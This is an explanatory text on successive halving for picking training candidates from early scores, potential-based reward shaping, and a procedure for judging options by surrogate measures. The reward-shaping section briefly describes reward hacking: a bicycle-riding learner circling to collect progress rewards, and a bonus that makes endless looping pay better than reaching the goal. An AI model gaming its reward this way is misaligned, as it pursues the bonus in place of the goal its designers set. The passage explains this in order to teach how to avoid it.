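Sometimes an evaluator can run a few long trials but not one for every candidate. Successive halving gives every candidate a short trial, drops the worse half, and gives the rest more time. It repeats this until one or two remain. Machine learning researchers often use it to choose settings for training.

The eventual winner only has to be in the better half at each stage, not in first place. This is a weaker requirement than having early scores identify the winner, and it fits the finding that early rankings of language models were better at ruling out bad options than at identifying the best one. The method can still fail when performance curves cross. The table gives invented scores for eight candidates after one, two, four and eight weeks of training.

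| Candidate | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 54 | 56 | 60 |
| B | 48 | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| C | 46 | 49 | 55 | 67 |
| D | 45 | 46 | 48 | 52 |
| E | 44 | 51 | 62 | 75 |
| F | 41 | 43 | 47 | 55 |
| G | 40 | 41 | 43 | 47 |
| H | 37 | 38 | 40 | 44 |

If the first cut comes after one week, A, B, C and D survive. After two weeks A and B are left, and after four weeks only A. A finishes with 60 points, but three of the dropped candidates would have scored higher. E, which would have scored highest, missed the first cut by one point.

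If the first cut comes after two weeks, E is already in second place. A, B, C and E go on to week 4, E and A go on to week 8, and E wins easily.

| First cut | Candidate-weeks of training | Final choice | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 week | 8 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 20 | A | 60 |
| After 2 weeks | 16 + 8 + 8 = 32 | E | 75 |
| None | 64 | E | 75 |

The longer minimum trial requires 60% more training than the short one but half as much as training everyone to the end. It works here because E overtakes C and D between the first and second weeks. If E had needed five weeks to catch up, even a four-week minimum might have eliminated it. The right minimum depends on when curves of this kind usually cross, which the evaluator can learn only from full-length runs.

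Random retesting can supply some of those runs. If the evaluator randomly picks one of the four candidates dropped after week 1 and trains it for the remaining seven weeks, the total rises from 20 candidate-weeks to 27. The chance of finding E this time is only one in four, but after several such contests the evaluator will know whether the first cut tends to come too early. Hyperband, a later method, runs successive halving several times with different minimum trial lengths, so the result depends less on any one choice. The evaluator can also fit a curve to each candidate's scores and rank candidates by their predicted later performance, although those predictions can be wrong.

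### Rewards for progress that leave the goal unchanged

The methods above help people choose between options. A trial-and-error learner has a further problem if its only reward comes at the end of a long series of steps. Rewarding progress along the way speeds up learning, but it can also teach the learner to collect the extra rewards instead of reaching the goal. In a 1999 paper, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell describe a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles.

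Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close it is to the goal. Whenever the learner moves from s to a new state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The learner gains by reaching a state with a high potential, but pays that potential back when it leaves.

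Take a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. With discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away, and so on along the path. Only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If final states have a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the learner took. The same holds for a task that never ends if potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, because γⁿ shrinks to zero. Every policy, or rule for choosing actions, therefore loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the policy that was best before is still the best.

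Suppose a learner must go from a start to a midpoint, then to a point near the goal, then to the goal, where it receives a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and let the four potentials be 0, 1, 2 and 0. The extra rewards for the three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and −2, and their discounted total is 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0. Going from the start to the midpoint and back brings extra rewards of 0.9 and −1, and their discounted total is also 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The learner gets immediate encouragement for moving forward but gains nothing by going in circles.

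Now suppose the designer pays 1 point for each step forward before the last and charges nothing for going back. Reaching the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Going back and forth between the start and the midpoint forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Such a bonus isn't always harmful, and an extra point for each untried button helped language models explore. But Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any extra reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one task.

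Ideally, each state's potential equals its value under the best policy. Even a learner that maximizes only the next reward would then act well. In this example, the values are 0.81 at the start, 0.9 at the midpoint and 1 near the goal. A step forward from the start brings 0.9·0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while standing still brings 0.9·0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081, so the feedback that was delayed now immediately favors moving forward. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the problem, so in practice designers have to guess the potentials.

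A bad guess leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it harder to find, because high potentials in a dead end will attract the learner there at first. A learner that stops exploring early may never find the best policy. The guarantee also no longer holds if a time limit ends the task in a state whose potential is not zero, because the learner then keeps part of the extra reward. The guarantee covers only the goal that the designer wrote down, so if that goal is to collect as many hearts from chatbot users as possible, potential-based rewards will help the program collect them.

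### A procedure for evaluators

Someone who has to judge options by early scores can combine these ideas in four steps.

1. **State the horizon.** Before looking at any scores, write down which outcome matters and when. In the earlier straight-line example, the same early measure was an excellent guide to performance after one period and pointed the wrong way after ten, so "does this measure work?" has no answer without a date.

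2. **Check whether early and late rankings agreed in the past.** Use options of the same kind, because participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally found that a forecast based on notification tests could mislead in ranking tests. Compare the effects of treatments, and not only the results of individuals. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for HTA Decision Making*, a guide to medical evidence, lists both kinds of association, along with a plausible biological mechanism, as levels of evidence for a surrogate. Take small samples for what they are. If 20 past trials contain no reversals, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

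3. **Keep some long trials.** Choose them at random and include options that started badly. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments are very valuable for checking a forecast, and that nobody can validate one without them.

4. **Recheck after the measure becomes a target.** One workshop participant described how a company might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then start sending users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the old relation with day 60 might no longer hold. The evaluator needs new long trials that began after people started trying to raise the score.
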